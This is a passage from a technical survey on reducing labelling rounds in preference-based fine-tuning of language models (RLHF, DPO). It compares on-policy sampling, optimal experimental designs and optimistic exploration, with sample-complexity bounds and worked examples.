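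A corollary compares the two approaches for rewards of bounded size. To reach parameter error q, one-round learning needs at least order C(R)/q² comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs a total of order

max(R²/q², log(R/q)·C(R)),

up to further logarithms. Both pay for poor coverage. In the one-round bound, C(R) multiplies 1/q², so a stricter target makes poor coverage more expensive. With on-policy sampling, it multiplies only the number of rounds.

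This advantage appears at high accuracy. The bound on the divergence contains a 1/d² term, so when d = 10 it is uninformative for targets looser than about 0.01. The running example allows a divergence of 0.1, so this bound doesn't rule out reaching that target in one round with fewer comparisons. A gap of order d also remains between the upper and lower bounds in the cases that Kim and colleagues compare.

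### Trading rounds for smaller batches

The contraction factor η is a choice. To get from R to q in exactly T rounds, the developer needs η = (q/R)^(1/T), and the required batch size is proportional to 1/η². The total number of comparisons therefore scales as

T·(R/q)^(2/T).

This trade-off follows from Kim and colleagues' conditions, though they don't work it out. The table shows it for the running example, where (R/q)² is 1,000. One unit is the batch size at which the recursion would leave the initial error unchanged.

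| Rounds | Error divided by, each round | Comparisons per round | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 32 | 63 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 |

A second round cuts the number of comparisons by 94%, and a third halves what remains. Later rounds save little. The formula reaches its minimum of about 19 at seven rounds, but the proof requires the first update to reduce the error to 1/(2τ), which is half of R when B = 1. Batches therefore can't shrink much below four units, and using more than five rounds only increases the total.

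The calculation applies when coverage determines the batch size, which happens when C(10) is above about 7,400 with the proof's constants. It also assumes that coverage improves at the slowest permitted rate. If coverage improves faster, two or three rounds achieve most of the possible saving.

The two-round scheme of Zhao and colleagues fits the same pattern. Once the parameter error is down to 1, C(r) is at most e², and one more batch of ordinary size is enough. Reducing the error from 10 to 1 in one step takes a first batch of 100 units, compared with 5.6 units in the four-round schedule. Extra rounds therefore help mainly by letting the developer collect the large amount of early data in smaller batches.

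Batches can also vary in size. The batch needed to shrink the current error by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². Poor coverage dominates this ratio when r is large, and the required precision dominates when r is small, because C(r) is then close to 1. If C(r) grows faster than r² by some fixed power, each early batch can be smaller than the one before by a constant factor. After about log R rounds the error is of order 1, and a single large batch then brings it to any chosen target. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in this schedule doesn't depend on ε. The total number of comparisons is of the same order as the first and last batches together.

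With C(r) = e^(2r) and η = 1/e, three rounds reduce the error in the running example from 10 to 0.5, and the fourth batch is the last. The second batch can be about 1/40,000 the size of the first. Tightening the target from 0.01 to 0.000001 makes the last batch 10,000 times larger, which is still less than 1% the size of the first, and doesn't add a round.

To follow this schedule, a developer would have to know roughly how coverage changes with the error, and that relationship depends on the unknown π*. The schedule also puts the most labelling at the start of the project, when buyers usually discard the most data.

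Extra rounds save less if the labels come from a reward model that outputs exact score differences. Kim and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this case, with a different coverage coefficient. The number of rounds is again logarithmic, but the batch size grows as 1/η instead of 1/η² because the labels have no noise to average out. The reward model's error then limits how close the policy can get to π*.

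### Whether the latest model explores enough

On-policy DPO samples from the latest policy and never seeks out uncertain responses. Earlier work had concluded that this kind of passive sampling can fail badly. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, consider a single prompt with two responses and a sufficiently small τ. They show that for some π0, online DPO can run for as many as

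½·exp(1/(8τ))

rounds and, with constant probability, every policy it produces is at least 1/8 below the optimum. Each of these rounds collects one comparison. For τ = 0.01 the limit is about 134,000 comparisons. For τ = 0.1 it is less than two, so the result has no force in the running example.

The proof uses the same idea as the refusal example. Xie and colleagues prove the result for online DPO, which refits to all earlier comparisons after each new one. They say it also holds for DPO with large batches and for offline DPO. They also present a variant of DPO with an exploration bonus that avoids the exponential requirement, so the result doesn't cover every learner.

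Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound that does apply to learners that explore. It covers any algorithm that obtains responses by sampling from policies in the linear class, which includes π0. Let C* be an upper limit on the ratio π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), let Y be the number of possible responses, and let rewards differ by at most 1. An algorithm that works on all such problems needs either at least Y/8 numerical ratings or at least order

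min(e^(τ²d/2), e^(1/(2τ)), C*)

sampled responses. The hard problem hides one good response that π0 rarely gives. The algorithm can search for a parameter that makes this response likely, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or draw about C* responses from π0 until it appears. With d = 10 and τ = 0.1 the first term is 1.05, so this bound is also empty in the running example. It becomes informative when d is at least about 1/τ³, or 1,000 features for τ = 0.1.

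This bound counts generated responses, but not all of them need to be rated. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that samples many pairs from π0 but requests ratings only when the features of the two responses differ in a direction that earlier ratings barely cover. It then samples from an exploratory policy, refitting the reward after each rated pair. The number of ratings is of order d²/(τ·min(ε, τ)), up to logarithms, with no coverage factor, although the number of generated responses still grows with C*. The algorithm needs few ratings but many updates, so it doesn't reduce the number of rounds.

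Kim and colleagues cite both lower bounds as evidence that any learner starting from π0 needs a number of samples about as large as the coverage coefficient. Neither bound proves that every such learner needs that many labels, but on-policy DPO does need them, because it sends every pair it samples to annotators.

Their theorem is consistent with these results because it applies only to batches above the coverage threshold. Below the threshold, on-policy DPO may never sample the responses it needs. Above it, the theorem describes how fast the error falls, which the earlier lower bounds don't determine. Kim and colleagues argue that this is the practical regime because DPO is effective only there. But a model can improve substantially over π0 without coming close to π*, so successful DPO training doesn't show that a batch has passed the threshold.

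The threshold depends on the problem. The general bound is C(R) ≤ e^(2R), or about 485 million in the running example. When the optimal policy is nearly uniform over d responses with unrelated rewards, Kim and colleagues show that C(R) is of order e^(√2·R)/d, which is about 140,000 for d = 10. They note that C(R) can also be far smaller and may grow only polynomially in R. Lowering τ raises R. At τ = 0.01 the general bound is e^200, and no batch size would help if coverage were anywhere near that poor.

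A developer can avoid some of the labelling cost without a new exploration method. In the refusal example, the developer could drop pairs of identical responses before sending the batch to annotators. The first 400,000 pairs would then need about 36 labels and the second 400,000 about 19,000. The developer would still have to generate 1.6 million responses, but this costs much less than asking people to compare them. Filtering doesn't help when π0 is so unlikely to give the missing response that no realistic number of samples would contain it. Kim and colleagues instead remove the threshold in the linear setting by mixing on-policy pairs with comparisons chosen before training.

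## One or two rounds with comparisons chosen in advance

On-policy DPO needs large batches when coverage is poor because annotators label only what the latest model produces. A developer who knows the feature vectors can instead calculate, before labelling, which comparisons would determine all d reward weights. Kim and colleagues use such comparisons to reduce the number of rounds to two, with a batch size that does not depend on the coverage coefficient. If the reward is linear in known features, one round can reach the best possible rate.

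### Choosing what to measure

Suppose for the moment that annotators give numerical ratings. A design μ specifies the share of labels that each candidate feature vector ψ receives, and its information matrix is M(μ) = E[ψψᵀ]. After n ratings with noise of variance 1, the least-squares prediction for ψ has variance

ψᵀ M(μ)⁻¹ ψ / n.

A G-optimal design makes the largest value of ψᵀM(μ)⁻¹ψ over all candidates as small as possible.

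Suppose the three candidates are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). If the developer splits the labels evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), M has ½ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its inverse has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The value is then 2 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2·(¼ + ¼) = 1 for (½, ½). The table compares this split with two others.

| Shares of the labels | Value for (1, 0) | Value for (0, 1) | Value for (½, ½) |
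|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.56 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The even split is G-optimal. It assigns no comparisons to (½, ½), which is the average of the other two vectors, so their labels already predict it.

No design can do better than 2 here. Averaged over the design's own labels, ψᵀM⁻¹ψ equals the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d, and the largest value can't be below the average. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design always attains this limit, and that the same design maximizes the determinant of M. Statisticians call a design with the largest determinant D-optimal, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes this criterion as particularly popular for collecting preferences. The logarithm of the determinant is concave, so standard methods can maximize it.

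Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the theorem from single vectors to lists of responses. They also show that with d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct lists, however many candidate lists there are. For ten features, the limit is 55 lists.

### Designs for comparisons

Comparisons give information only about reward differences, so a method for choosing them in advance has to select from the feature differences b = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′) between responses to the same prompt. A method meant for choosing individual responses to rate could waste many comparison labels on a response whose alternatives all have the same features, since b would be zero for each of those pairs.

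*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) handles this by listing every difference b between two responses to the same prompt in a pool, then computing the design over those differences. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem then applies directly, so bᵀM⁻¹b is at most d for every pair in the pool.

Kim and colleagues want a design that works like a policy, in which the developer draws a prompt and then draws both responses independently. They build one in four steps and call it a preferential G-optimal design.

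1. For each prompt x, find a distribution over responses that minimizes the largest value of (φ − φ̄)ᵀV_x⁻¹(φ − φ̄), where φ̄ and V_x are the mean and covariance of the features under that distribution.
2. Centre the features of every response by subtracting φ̄ for its prompt.
3. Compute one G-optimal design over all prompts and responses together, using the centred features, and keep only how often it uses each prompt.
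4. Draw prompts at those frequencies, and draw both responses from the distribution found in step 1.

The minimum in step 1 is d. To prove this, Kim and colleagues add a constant feature of 1 to every response and apply the original theorem in d + 1 dimensions, which gives d + 1. The constant feature accounts for exactly 1 of that total, leaving d for the centred features.

Combining the designs costs another factor of d. Write z for a centred feature vector, V_g for the covariance under the final design and M_g for the information matrix from step 3. Step 1 implies that d·V_x − zzᵀ has no negative eigenvalues for any response to x. Averaging over the design from step 3 gives the same relation between d·V_g and M_g, so

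zᵀV_g⁻¹z ≤ d·zᵀM_g⁻¹z ≤ d².

Kim and colleagues leave open whether better prompt frequencies could lower this bound to order d. The extra factor comes from choosing the responses one prompt at a time. A developer who is free to choose whole pairs can avoid it, since the design of Scheid and colleagues achieves d. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a similar loss in a related problem, where using a G-optimal design instead of one fitted to the distribution of contexts adds a factor of √d to the regret.

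### Two rounds with the preferential design

Kim and colleagues' algorithm changes only the sampling in on-policy DPO. In both rounds, the sampling distribution gives half its weight to the preferential design and half to the normal prompts with responses from the latest policy. The developer releases the policy from round two. Because the design never changes, the developer can prepare the design's share of both batches before training starts.

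Round one makes the fitted parameter ŵ₁ accurate in every direction that the design measures. The bound of d² then limits how far the new policy π̂₁ can be from the optimal one on any response:

log(π*(a|x)/π̂₁(a|x)) ≤ 2d·√((ŵ₁ − w*)ᵀV_g(ŵ₁ − w*)).

Once the square root is of order 1/d, π̂₁ gives each response with at least a constant fraction of the probability π* gives it. Responses drawn from π̂₁ in round two therefore measure the error on the responses π* is likely to give. Round one needs only its designed half, so the developer could leave out the pairs from π0. The procedure would then resemble the two-stage algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, with a designed first batch replacing their assumption that π0 covers every response.

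The theorem bounds the parameter error in the norm defined by V(π*), the feature covariance of responses from the optimal policy. For rewards of bounded size and any q up to order 1/d, it guarantees

(ŵ₂ − w*)ᵀ V(π*) (ŵ₂ − w*) ≤ q²

with high probability when each round has order d·R²/q² comparisons, up to logarithms. Neither C(R) nor λ appears.

This norm tracks suboptimality much more closely than plain distance does. The expression on the left is the variance, over responses from π*, of the error in the policy's log-probabilities. By the quadratic bound, the loss in J is of order τq². Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that the loss lies between two constant multiples of the squared error in this norm, so it also can't be much smaller.

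In the earlier case of two equally likely responses with rewards 1 apart, the optimal parameter is 10. A fitted parameter of 7 has an error of 3, about ten times the distance-based target in the running example, but the resulting policy gives the better response 99.9% of the time and loses less than 0.0002. Measuring the error with V(π*) removes λ from the theorem.

With q² = ε/τ and R = B/τ, the batch size is dB²/(τε), or 10,000 in the running example. But the condition on q is stricter than the target here, requiring q to be about 0.1 instead of 0.32, which raises the batch size to 100,000. With the same curvature factor as for on-policy DPO, each round needs about 5.5 million comparisons, or 11 million for both rounds. On-policy DPO needs twice that total in its best case and far more when coverage is poor.

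Most of this requirement comes from the bound of d². If the designed half used whole pairs chosen by the method of Scheid and colleagues, the same proof would need q only up to order 1/√d. That is 0.32 in the running example, so the total would fall to about 1.1 million.

### What a single designed round achieves

Scheid and colleagues collect all their comparisons in one round and use no KL penalty. They fit the reward weights and pick the response with the highest fitted reward for each prompt. With n comparisons, the reward of the chosen response is within order d/√n of the best available reward, up to logarithmic factors, even on the worst prompt in the pool. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d²/ε² comparisons.

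They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any algorithm that labels n pairs, so in the worst case further rounds could save only constant and logarithmic factors. *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a similar limit for finding a good option among d unrelated ones, where adaptive sampling beats the best fixed design by only a logarithmic factor. It then studies whether a linear structure allows larger gains.

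In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, the design matters more than the number of rounds. Only one of L questions has an answer that gives information about a certain feature. If the developer labels all questions equally often, their argument bounds the squared prediction error by order dL/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With the optimal design, the bound for ratings is of order d²/n, regardless of L.

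With a KL penalty, the squared error is what determines the loss. If every reward difference has a squared error of at most order d²/n, the quadratic bound gives a requirement of d²/(τε). That is still a factor of d above the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues for small ε. Han and colleagues show how to remove it by averaging the error over responses from π* instead of taking the worst response. For a design D and large enough n, they prove

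J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/n)·tr(I·Σ_D⁻¹),

where C is a constant. I is the Fisher information of the optimal policy, which equals V(π*) for linear policies, and Σ_D equals τ² times the information matrix M of the labelled pairs. (The inverse covers only directions that comparisons can reveal.) A lower bound with the same trace shows that, for a given design, no other way of fitting the policy can improve on this by more than a constant on average.

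The trace is small for a G-optimal design over pairs. If b is the feature difference between two independent responses from π*, the average of bbᵀ is 2V(π*), so

tr(V(π*)·M⁻¹) = ½·E[bᵀM⁻¹b] ≤ d/2.

If the developer could sample every pair from π*, M would be 2V(π*), and the trace would be d/2 when V(π*) has full rank. By this criterion, a batch designed before training is at least as good as an on-policy batch from a perfectly trained model, and it can be much better when most on-policy pairs are duplicates.

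One designed round therefore needs order d/(τε) comparisons, the best possible rate for small ε. In the running example, the large-sample variance of the maximum-likelihood fit gives an expected loss of at most 5.1·d/(4τn), where 5.1 is the curvature factor. About 13,000 comparisons bring this bound down to 0.01. The 13,000 figure is an approximation for the average case, whereas the 11 million for the two-round algorithm is a high-probability guarantee with loose constants. Han and colleagues' guarantee requires a minimum sample size that depends on the assumed bounds on the model's scores and their derivatives, and those bounds can be large for a language model.

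Curvature can still justify a second round. A G-optimal design favours pairs of responses whose features differ as much as possible. Their rewards may also differ greatly, which makes each label less informative. A second batch that compares good responses with each other avoids many of these pairs. When B = 1, the possible gain is only about 27%.

Multi-step tasks also allow a single labelling stage. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that first explores without human feedback to collect varied trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Annotators then compare these trajectories, and the algorithm learns the reward from their answers. The exploration can take many steps without keeping annotators waiting.

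### Whether a language model meets the conditions

These results depend on having a complete list of candidates. In the refusal example, a developer who already has the correct answer can put it next to the refusal in every pair, and then needs about 5,000 labels in one round. Without that answer, the developer has to sample pairs from π0 and needs 56 million of them.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Scheid and colleagues and Han and colleagues select pairs from a pool of generated responses. The design then protects only against errors on responses whose features resemble those in the pool. In the refusal example, a pool of eight responses from π0 has a 0.04% chance of containing the correct answer. Finding it takes about 22,000 generations on average, which may be feasible. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates generation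 from labelling, by collecting a batch of trajectory pairs and then using a D-optimal design to select which to label.

The developer also needs the prompts in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if prompts arrive one at a time and an adversary can choose them, no algorithm can guarantee that its worst-case error will shrink, however many labels it collects, because the adversary can hold back the prompts that would reveal some direction of the reward. A fixed pool of typical user prompts is a reasonable substitute when future prompts resemble those in the pool.

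A design over pairs is easier to compute than the preferential construction. Kim and colleagues need a separate design for every prompt and leave open how to avoid this, whereas a design over pairs needs only one optimization. With 100,000 prompts and eight responses to each, there are 2.8 million candidate pairs, and Mukherjee and colleagues find that computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of candidates. The computation becomes harder if annotators rank larger groups. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) considers every group of a given size from a collection of items. Standard solvers can't handle that many groups, so it uses a randomized algorithm.

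Known features are the hardest condition to meet. Scheid and colleagues suggest taking them from a text encoder or from the initial model with its last layer removed. If the true reward depends on a trait these features miss, the design doesn't account for that trait when selecting comparisons. With ten features, all 13,000 labels could go to the same 55 pairs, about 240 per pair. Such a dataset would estimate the ten weights very accurately but provide almost no information about an eleventh trait. The calculation also treats repeated labels of a pair as independent, which would require many different annotators.

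Using more features reduces this risk but requires more comparisons. For a reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer, the formula that gave 13,000 comparisons gives about 5.2 million, nearly four times what the Llama 2 project collected. This is an upper bound, and fewer comparisons are enough if the optimal policy's responses vary along only some directions in the feature space.

Features also change when the developer trains the whole network. Han and colleagues therefore describe each pair by how its score difference responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The best design then depends on the trained model, so they compute the design at π0 instead. They prove that this design is within a constant factor of the best one, but the factor depends on how far training moves the parameters. Their analysis assumes that every prompt has responses that differ clearly in every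 direction the comparisons can reveal, which is unlikely for narrow prompts such as arithmetic questions.

Their experiments suggest that an approximate design can still help. In synthetic problems that satisfy the linear model, the design computed at π0 did almost as well as one computed at the true optimum, while sampling pairs in proportion to their probability under π0 did poorly. When they fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using only 175 comparisons, designed selection gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary selection, both when choosing prompts and when choosing two of eight responses.

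A larger test with Pythia-2.8B used subsets selected from 160,800 existing pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, each containing half or 60% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against the dataset's chosen responses, and the model trained on designed data won more often than the baseline. Both language models are small, and every run used a single selected dataset, so these tests support choosing pairs carefully but don't show that a second round would be unnecessary.

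A developer could recompute the features after training on the first batch and use them to design another batch. This would again require a sequence of rounds, but because the features have changed rather than because π0 missed important responses. The theorems assume fixed features, so they don't bound how many of these rounds a language model would need.

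## How far rounds can be reduced without a coverage assumption

A designed batch can replace later rounds only if the pool of candidate responses already contains the important ones. Other algorithms search for missing responses during training, so they need neither such a pool nor good coverage by π0. But their theorems assume that the developer refits the model after every label, so a million labels require a million updates. For linear rewards, the developer can skip nearly all of these updates with little loss.

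### Overestimating rewards on purpose

Deliberately underestimating uncertain rewards lets a developer learn from one batch that covers only π*. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses an algorithm called KL-UCB, which overestimates them instead. After each label, the developer fits a reward r̂ by least squares and adds a bonus b, the largest error consistent with the data for each response. The developer then samples the next response from π_t, the optimal policy for the inflated reward r̂ + b.

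With high probability, the remaining error Δ = r̂ + b − r* lies between 0 and 2b for every response. The argument for underestimated rewards now runs in reverse, so the mean of Δ² is largest at π_t instead of π*, and the quadratic bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (1/τ)·E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ (4/τ)·E_{π_t}[b²].

Coverage by π0 no longer matters, because the developer samples from π_t. A response whose reward is overestimated either appears often enough for labels to correct the estimate or is so rare under π_t that it causes little loss.

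The eluder coefficient d_E limits how much squared uncertainty can add up over n labels. For linear rewards it is of order d·log n. The regret is therefore of order

(d_E/τ)·log(nN/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. (The printed theorem makes the bonus proportional to this logarithm, but the stated regret requires its square root.) Dividing by n gives the average suboptimality, which falls to ε after about d²/(τε) labels, up to logarithms. In the running example that is 100,000 labels and as many updates.

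This theorem is for numerical ratings, and the extension to comparisons appears only as a remark. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a version for Bradley–Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1. Up to logarithms, its regret is of order

min(d_E/τ, √(d_E·n)).

The second term doesn't depend on τ and is the smaller of the two when the penalty is weak. The two terms cross when the average suboptimality is about τ, the same crossover as in the bounds on the number of comparisons.

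### What happens without the bonus

The bonus is difficult to compute for a neural network, so a developer would prefer to omit it. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, each pair contains one response from the optimal policy for the fitted reward and one from π0, and the developer refits the reward after every comparison. The regret is still logarithmic in n, but it includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/τ.

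Wang and colleagues simplify the analysis and remove d_E from the bound. Take any two policies that are optimal for some rewards between 0 and 1. The probabilities they give to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2/τ). Labels collected under any earlier policy therefore also limit the error under the policy that matters now. After t labels, suboptimality is at most of order

(1/τ)·e^(2/τ)·log(nN/δ)/t.

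Adding this up over n labels gives a regret of order (1/τ)·e^(2/τ)·log n·log(nN/δ).

The argument works for any sequence of earlier policies, including one that never changes, so a developer who cares only about the final policy could collect every pair from π0 and train once. This gives the one-round guarantee described earlier. The exponential factor in that guarantee is only e^(1/τ), so the greedy theorem doesn't improve on it.

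Updating reduces regret, since users would otherwise keep receiving responses from π0, but the developer doesn't need to update after every label. If the developer refits only when the number of labels has doubled, the current policy always uses at least half the labels collected so far. The bound then at most doubles, and a million labels need only about 20 updates. The bound for this schedule follows from Wang and colleagues' proof, although they state the theorem for one update per label.

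The exponential factor, e^(2/τ), limits where this is useful. It is 7.4 at τ = 1 but 485 million at τ = 0.1. Wang and colleagues find that the greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when e^(2/τ)·log n is below d_E. For linear rewards, this means roughly e^(2/τ) < d. With ten features, τ would have to be at least 0.87, and τ = 0.1 would require more than 485 million features.

Their simulation shows the same pattern. It has three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, and collects 5,000 ratings per run. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret when the penalty was weak enough. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports similar regret for both approaches in a small linear problem with τ = 1, with greedy sampling slightly worse.

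### Exploration with weak penalties and large rewards

The exploratory variant of DPO by Xie and colleagues, called XPO, avoids both the exponential dependence on 1/τ and the explicit calculation of uncertainty. Each iteration compares a response from the latest policy with one from π0. The developer then minimizes the usual DPO loss plus

α·Σ log π(a′),

where the sum runs over the responses a′ that π0 has given so far. A positive α rewards the new policy for moving probability away from those responses. In DPO, a policy's log-probabilities also represent an estimate of the reward, so this term has the same effect as an optimistic estimate for responses that π0 rarely gives.

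The theorem replaces coverage by π0 with a quantity called coverability. Let μ be any fixed distribution over responses to each prompt. Then

C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x),

where the largest ratio is over all candidate policies and responses. C_cov is small if some distribution would cover every candidate policy, even if nobody knows that distribution. In the refusal example, a μ that gives each response half the time has ratios of at most 2, so C_cov is at most 2 despite π0's poor coverage.

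If log(π/π0) is at most of order B/τ for every candidate policy, XPO needs on the order of

e^(4B)·B²·C_cov·log M/ε²

comparisons, where M is the number of candidate policies. In the running example this is about 550,000·C_cov·log M, before further logarithms. The bound keeps the older 1/ε² rate, although Xie and colleagues expect a tighter one to hold for strong penalties. They also expect the optimization problem to become harder as τ falls, because the added term makes the objective non-convex.

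XPO's theorem assumes that the developer collects one comparison per iteration and uses validation data to choose the best policy. Xie and colleagues write that the guarantee also holds with fewer iterations and larger batches, but the theorem doesn't give a number of rounds. They also warn against drawing both responses from the latest policy, which can prevent adequate exploration when τ is small, even if π0 has good coverage.

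Taking the second response from π0 causes a different problem when rewards are large. If π0's response is poor, almost any reasonable answer beats it, and the preference curve is flat in that range, which introduces a factor exponential in B. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove this factor by gradually improving the policy that supplies the second response.

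The SE-POPO algorithm divides training into intervals. Within an interval, the second response always comes from the same policy, while the main policy updates after every comparison. The main policy explores to increase its win rate against this fixed opponent rather than to find high estimated rewards. The policy that results from one interval generates the second response in the next.

A near-optimal win rate against a poor opponent doesn't guarantee a near-optimal reward, but it does guarantee a response whose reward is higher than the opponent's by a roughly constant amount. After about B intervals, the opponent is good enough for win rates to determine the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues prove the necessary inequality. Let y* be the best response, y the trained policy's response and y′ the opponent's response. If r*(y) − r*(y′) ≤ 1, then

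r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20B·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

If B is rounded up to the number of intervals, the total number of comparisons is of order d·B⁷·log N/ε². For B = 5, B⁷ is about 78,000, while the factor e^(4B) in XPO's bound is about 485 million.

The theorem measures suboptimality in plain reward, not in J, and makes the KL coefficient shrink as the intervals grow. It also assumes that the preference probabilities, rather than the rewards, are linear in d known features. Five intervals are enough for B = 5, whatever the dimension and target accuracy. But five intervals aren't five rounds, because the main policy changes after every comparison. Only the opponent stays fixed within an interval, changing four times in total. Chen and colleagues write that the method can use feedback in batches, but they don't prove how large the batches can be.

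| Algorithm | Labels needed for linear rewards | Conditions on the result | Updates in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-UCB | d²/(τε) | ratings, B = 1 | one per label |
| Optimistic sampling with comparisons | d²/(τε) | B = 1 | one per label |
| Greedy sampling | e^(2/τ)·d/(τε) | B = 1 | one per label |
| XPO | e^(4B)·B²·C_cov·d/ε² | low coverability | one per label |
| SE-POPO | B⁷·d²/ε² | plain reward, linear preference probabilities | one per label, with a fixed opponent in each of about B intervals |

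### Updating when the determinant has doubled

For linear rewards, the developer can decide when to update by measuring how much the data have changed. Let z be the feature difference between the two responses in a pair. After n comparisons, the information matrix is

Σ = 4I + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The starting value 4I keeps every squared uncertainty zᵀΣ⁻¹z at or below 1, because z has length at most 2. Suppose Σ_old is the matrix at the latest update and Σ_new includes the comparisons collected since then. For every direction z,

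zᵀΣ_old⁻¹z ≤ (det Σ_new/det Σ_old)·zᵀΣ_new⁻¹z.

This holds because the ratio of the two squared uncertainties is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ_old⁻¹Σ_new. New data can only add information, so all the eigenvalues are at least 1, and the largest can't exceed their product, which is the ratio of the determinants.

The developer can therefore keep the same policy until the determinant has doubled. Until then, the squared uncertainty calculated at the latest update is at most twice what it would be with all the data, so regret bounds grow by at most a factor of 2 if they sum squared uncertainties and at most √2 if they sum the uncertainties themselves.

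The determinant can double only a limited number of times. It starts at 4^d, and n comparisons can raise it to at most (4 + 4n/d)^d. The number of updates is therefore at most

d·log₂(1 + n/d).

With ten features and a million comparisons, this is 166 updates instead of a million. With 100 features it is about 1,330, and with 1,000 features almost 10,000.

The developer can also update less often by waiting for the determinant to grow by more than a factor of two, but older estimates can then become less accurate.

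| Growth in the determinant before an update | Largest number of updates for d = 10 and n = 1,000,000 | Largest increase in squared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 4 | 83 | 4 |
| 16 | 41 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1,024 |

The batches grow over time. If the comparisons cover all ten directions evenly, the determinant doubles whenever the total number of comparisons grows by about 7%. The last batch before the total reaches a million then has about 67,000 comparisons, while the first few are tiny. A developer could avoid the tiny batches by starting with a designed batch of, say, 10,000 comparisons that cover every direction evenly. At most 66 doublings would then remain before the total reaches a million.

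*Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) credits Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2011) with an algorithm that needs order d·log n policy changes. The algorithm attains the best possible regret rate when the number of options is at least exponential in d. Ruan and colleagues extend the guarantee to fewer options with an additional factor of log d.

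Their analysis distinguishes learners that rarely change policy, which can switch at any time, from learners in their batch model, which must fix the batch lengths in advance. The distinction matters less in RLHF because the determinant depends on features, not labels. A developer can keep generating pairs from the current policies until the determinant has doubled, then send the whole batch to annotators, so each update corresponds to one complete round of labelling.

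Choosing the update times from the data can also work better than updating more often on a fixed schedule. In simulations in *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019), rules that timed updates using the current confidence estimates had lower regret than a fixed schedule whose number of updates grew as the square root of time, even though the fixed schedule had made more policy changes by the end. In a problem with only two features, though, the rarely switching rules did worse than a standard algorithm that updates continually.

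### A sketch for KL-regularized comparisons

A limited literature search found no proof of the determinant rule for KL-regularized preferences. The following argument is only a sketch of how to combine the rule with optimistic rewards in the linear Bradley–Terry model.

1. The developer fits the reward weights to all earlier comparisons by maximum likelihood. Each response gets a bonus b equal to β times the uncertainty of φ(x,a) − φ₀(x), where φ₀(x) is the average feature vector of π0's responses. As in the batch algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, β bounds the error of the fit per unit of uncertainty.
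2. The main policy is the optimal policy for the inflated reward. Each pair contains one response from the main policy and one from π0.
3. The developer generates pairs until the determinant of Σ has doubled, sends the batch to annotators and returns to step 1.

Measuring rewards relative to π0's average response doesn't change any policy, because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. The argument for KL-UCB therefore applies:

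J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (4/τ)·E_{π_t}[b²]

≤ (4β²/τ)·E[zᵀΣ_old⁻¹z]

≤ (8β²/τ)·E[zᵀΣ_new⁻¹z].

Here z is the feature difference of a sampled pair. The second line holds because replacing π0's average features with those of a random response from π0 can't reduce the mean squared uncertainty. The third line uses the determinant rule.

By the elliptical potential bound, the squared uncertainties of n comparisons add up to order d·log(1 + n/d). The factor β² is of order κ²d, where κ is the curvature factor. Total regret is therefore of order κ²d²·log(1 + n/d)/τ, and reaching an average suboptimality of ε takes about

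n = κ²d²·log(1 + n/d)/(τε)

comparisons.

In the running example, this gives about 39 million comparisons in at most 219 rounds. The corrected batch theorem of Xiong and colleagues gives 285 million in 110 rounds. Both calculations leave out constants. Waiting for the determinant to grow fourfold would take about 82 million in at most 114 rounds. The sketch therefore saves comparisons by using the KL penalty, but the number of rounds remains proportional to d.

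As with the exploring algorithm, the developer can use the calculated uncertainty to choose the final policy without validation labels. A complete proof would also have to bound the fitting error simultaneously for all updates and relate the expected uncertainty to the uncertainty of the pairs actually sampled. Standard methods for both usually add logarithmic factors.

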